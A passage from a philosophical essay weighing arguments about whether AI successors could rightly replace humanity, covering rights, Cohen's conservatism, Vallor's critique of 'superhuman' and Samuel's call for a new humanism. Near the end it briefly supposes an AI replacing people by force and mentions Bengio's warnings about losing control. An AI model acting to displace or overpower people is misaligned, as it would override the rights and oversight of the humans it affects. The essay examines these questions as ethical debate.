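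If loyalty to humanity were the whole reason for resisting the aliens, then we ought to hope that our own fleet would win if it attacked a planet of peaceful six-legged farmers. Most people would be ashamed to hope for that. In both cases, the attack is wrong because the victims have a right not to be killed for their land. Alexander reaches the same conclusion by appealing to basic rights of life, liberty and property, and he thinks that aliens who would kill us for our planet are less superior than they believe.

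Rights also have an advantage over loyalty in an argument with somebody like Page, because he can see that humans have a right not to be killed even if he does not prefer them. Savulescu objected that Williams relied on a disputable theory, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what he already cares about. If that theory is true and Page feels no special attachment to humans, loyalty gives him no reason to protect them. Panickssery's argument has the same limit, since she describes her view as a preference that most people share, and Page may not share it.

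Loyalty then has a smaller role, limited to questions that rights leave open. It can give people a reason to keep having children, to decline to build any successor, and perhaps to save a human before an AI with as much to lose. The future of the species depends mostly on the first two choices.

### Keeping what we have

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended a different sort of attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism", an essay published in 2011, after his death. He held that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it that goes beyond the amount of value it contains. He was thinking partly of his college, All Souls. He did not want his colleagues to turn it into a different institution, even a slightly better one.

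Suppose an architect offers the bishop a slightly finer cathedral on the same hill if he first demolishes the old one. Someone who wants as much beauty as possible should accept. Cohen would refuse, because the old cathedral is a particular thing that deserves to go on existing, and the new one would not make up for its loss. He thought that people who only want to maximise value do not really value things, because they care about the value and would give up any particular thing for more of it. Regan's complaint about cups and their contents is very similar, but Cohen's also covers buildings and forests.

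Cohen distinguished this from personal attachment. He had used the same pencil eraser since he was a young lecturer and would not have wanted a better one, because it was *his*. He did not expect anyone else to care about it. But everybody has a reason to preserve the cathedral, including first-time visitors. So Cohen's argument, unlike Panickssery's, does not apply only to humans, and an alien who came across humanity would also have a reason to preserve it.

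His bias in favour of existing things has limits. He did not want to conserve injustice, which has no value to preserve, and he accepted that a large enough gain can sometimes justify a loss. If the bishop could use the stone to build a hospital for a starving city, it might be right to give up the cathedral. This protection is too weak for people. It would allow a large enough gain to justify replacing a woman, as it would a cathedral, when she ought to be able to refuse however large the gain. For living people, Kant's distinction between dignity and price gives the better answer.

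Cohen's argument gives a reason to protect the species that rights do not. Humanity outlasts every human being because people keep having children. If they stopped, no one's rights would be violated, but something valuable that might have continued would end. Cohen's argument explains why this would be sad even if excellent AIs replaced humanity, just as it would be sad if Venice sank, however good the new city on the mainland.

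Cohen's argument does not establish how much anyone must do to prevent human extinction. No particular couple is obliged to have a child, for example. The argument also gives no protection to most people alive today. Ten thousand people on a well-run island would keep the species going, so the other eight billion would have to rely on their rights as individuals. Finally, the argument favours preserving whatever happens to exist. If a civilisation of AIs had lasted a few centuries and had its own art and history, then by Cohen's reasoning we should preserve that as well.

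### Better at what?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, disputes what the word "superhuman" suggests, that the successors would have more of whatever makes humans valuable. Her May 2024 essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, grew out of an exchange with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a conference the year before. She asked him why he called AI superhuman when it had no empathy or self-awareness, and he asked in reply whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

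Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this definition reduces a human being to a versatile device for completing tasks. By that measure, Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of the Second World War, was the first superhuman machine, though a less versatile one. Cheetahs outrun us, but we don't call them superhuman. Superman deserves the name because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do, only more so, and not because he can lift things, which a forklift can also do. OpenAI's charter narrows the comparison further, to "most economically valuable work", which excludes activities such as playing with your children.

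Vallor and Bengio could both be right about their main points. The brain may be a machine, as Bengio suggests, and still do much besides completing tasks. Vallor admits that computational theories of the mind are respectable, though she doubts them. She objects that if people are measured by their output, they will start to see themselves as slow and unreliable machines, as factory owners have wanted them to for two centuries. That is a good reply to a Dataist or to anyone who thinks a person is worth what their work will sell for.

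Vallor's argument does little to answer Bengio's warnings about losing control, since something can be dangerous without being superhuman. She also takes it as settled that an AI tool is "dark inside". If an AI did come to love and grieve more deeply than we do, it would be superhuman in her sense, and she would need another reason for thinking that it should not displace us. The Superman comics may suggest that being stronger and kinder than other people does not entitle someone to take their homes.

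### What should humans become?

Sigal Samuel, the reporter who attended Faggella's symposium, thinks defenders of humanity need something more ambitious than a list of reasons to leave people alone. She grew up with a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one in each pocket. One reads "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She writes in Vox that more and more people working on AI have forgotten the second slip.

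Samuel is also dissatisfied with the pope. As she reads him, he is a humanist who finds value only in humans as they are now, and who would use technology to cure diseases but never to augment anyone. She objects that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed our diet and the new diet reshaped our jaws. Classical humanists replaced the belief that people need God to rescue them with confidence in people's own efforts, but they never had to ask what the species should become. She wants a new humanism that addresses this question. She thinks it is urgent because some technologists who like the idea of succession also want to escape democratic government, in space colonies or in cities run by companies.

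She is right that the question needs an answer, but she may be directing it at the wrong argument. The claim that every human being has dignity concerns how others must treat that person, and it is compatible with any number of changes to the human body. Human jaws, for example, became smaller without anyone losing rights. The pope's justification becomes conservative only if he adds that remaining "profoundly human" means refusing enhancement, which would need its own defence. Samuel's new humanism could adopt Panickssery's modest condition that each generation should endorse the change. This would permit a great deal of gradual change and forbid anyone to impose it.

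Alexander instead asks what a successor would have to be like before he could accept it. Consciousness comes first, and he suspects that its disappearance might be a total loss. Brain waves seem closely tied to consciousness in humans, and the AI of 2024 had nothing resembling them. He would also like the successors to be distinct individuals, but he doesn't know whether millions of copies of one model would behave like a nation or like a single hive. He hopes for art, philosophy and curiosity too. Any capable machine will study physics if that helps it make more paperclips, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a machine built ruthlessly for one goal might have none.

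Some of his optimism about successors would be easier to share if people could join them, as Altman and Musk once proposed. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. He points out that surgeons could have implanted swords in soldiers' arms, but nobody wanted them to. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but then the grandmasters stopped adding anything. People will merge with a tool when it restores something they have lost, as they do with cochlear implants. Keeping up with a superintelligence would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear whose brain it was.

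Humans don't need any of the traits on Alexander's list to deserve protection. A man with no ear for music and no interest in philosophy has the same right to his life as a composer. The list is for judging possible successors to humanity, and *Should The Future Be Human?* adds a more important condition. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force. He also thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with the final decision about humanity. But an AI that really respected people's rights would accept their refusal, so it could replace only those who were willing to be replaced.
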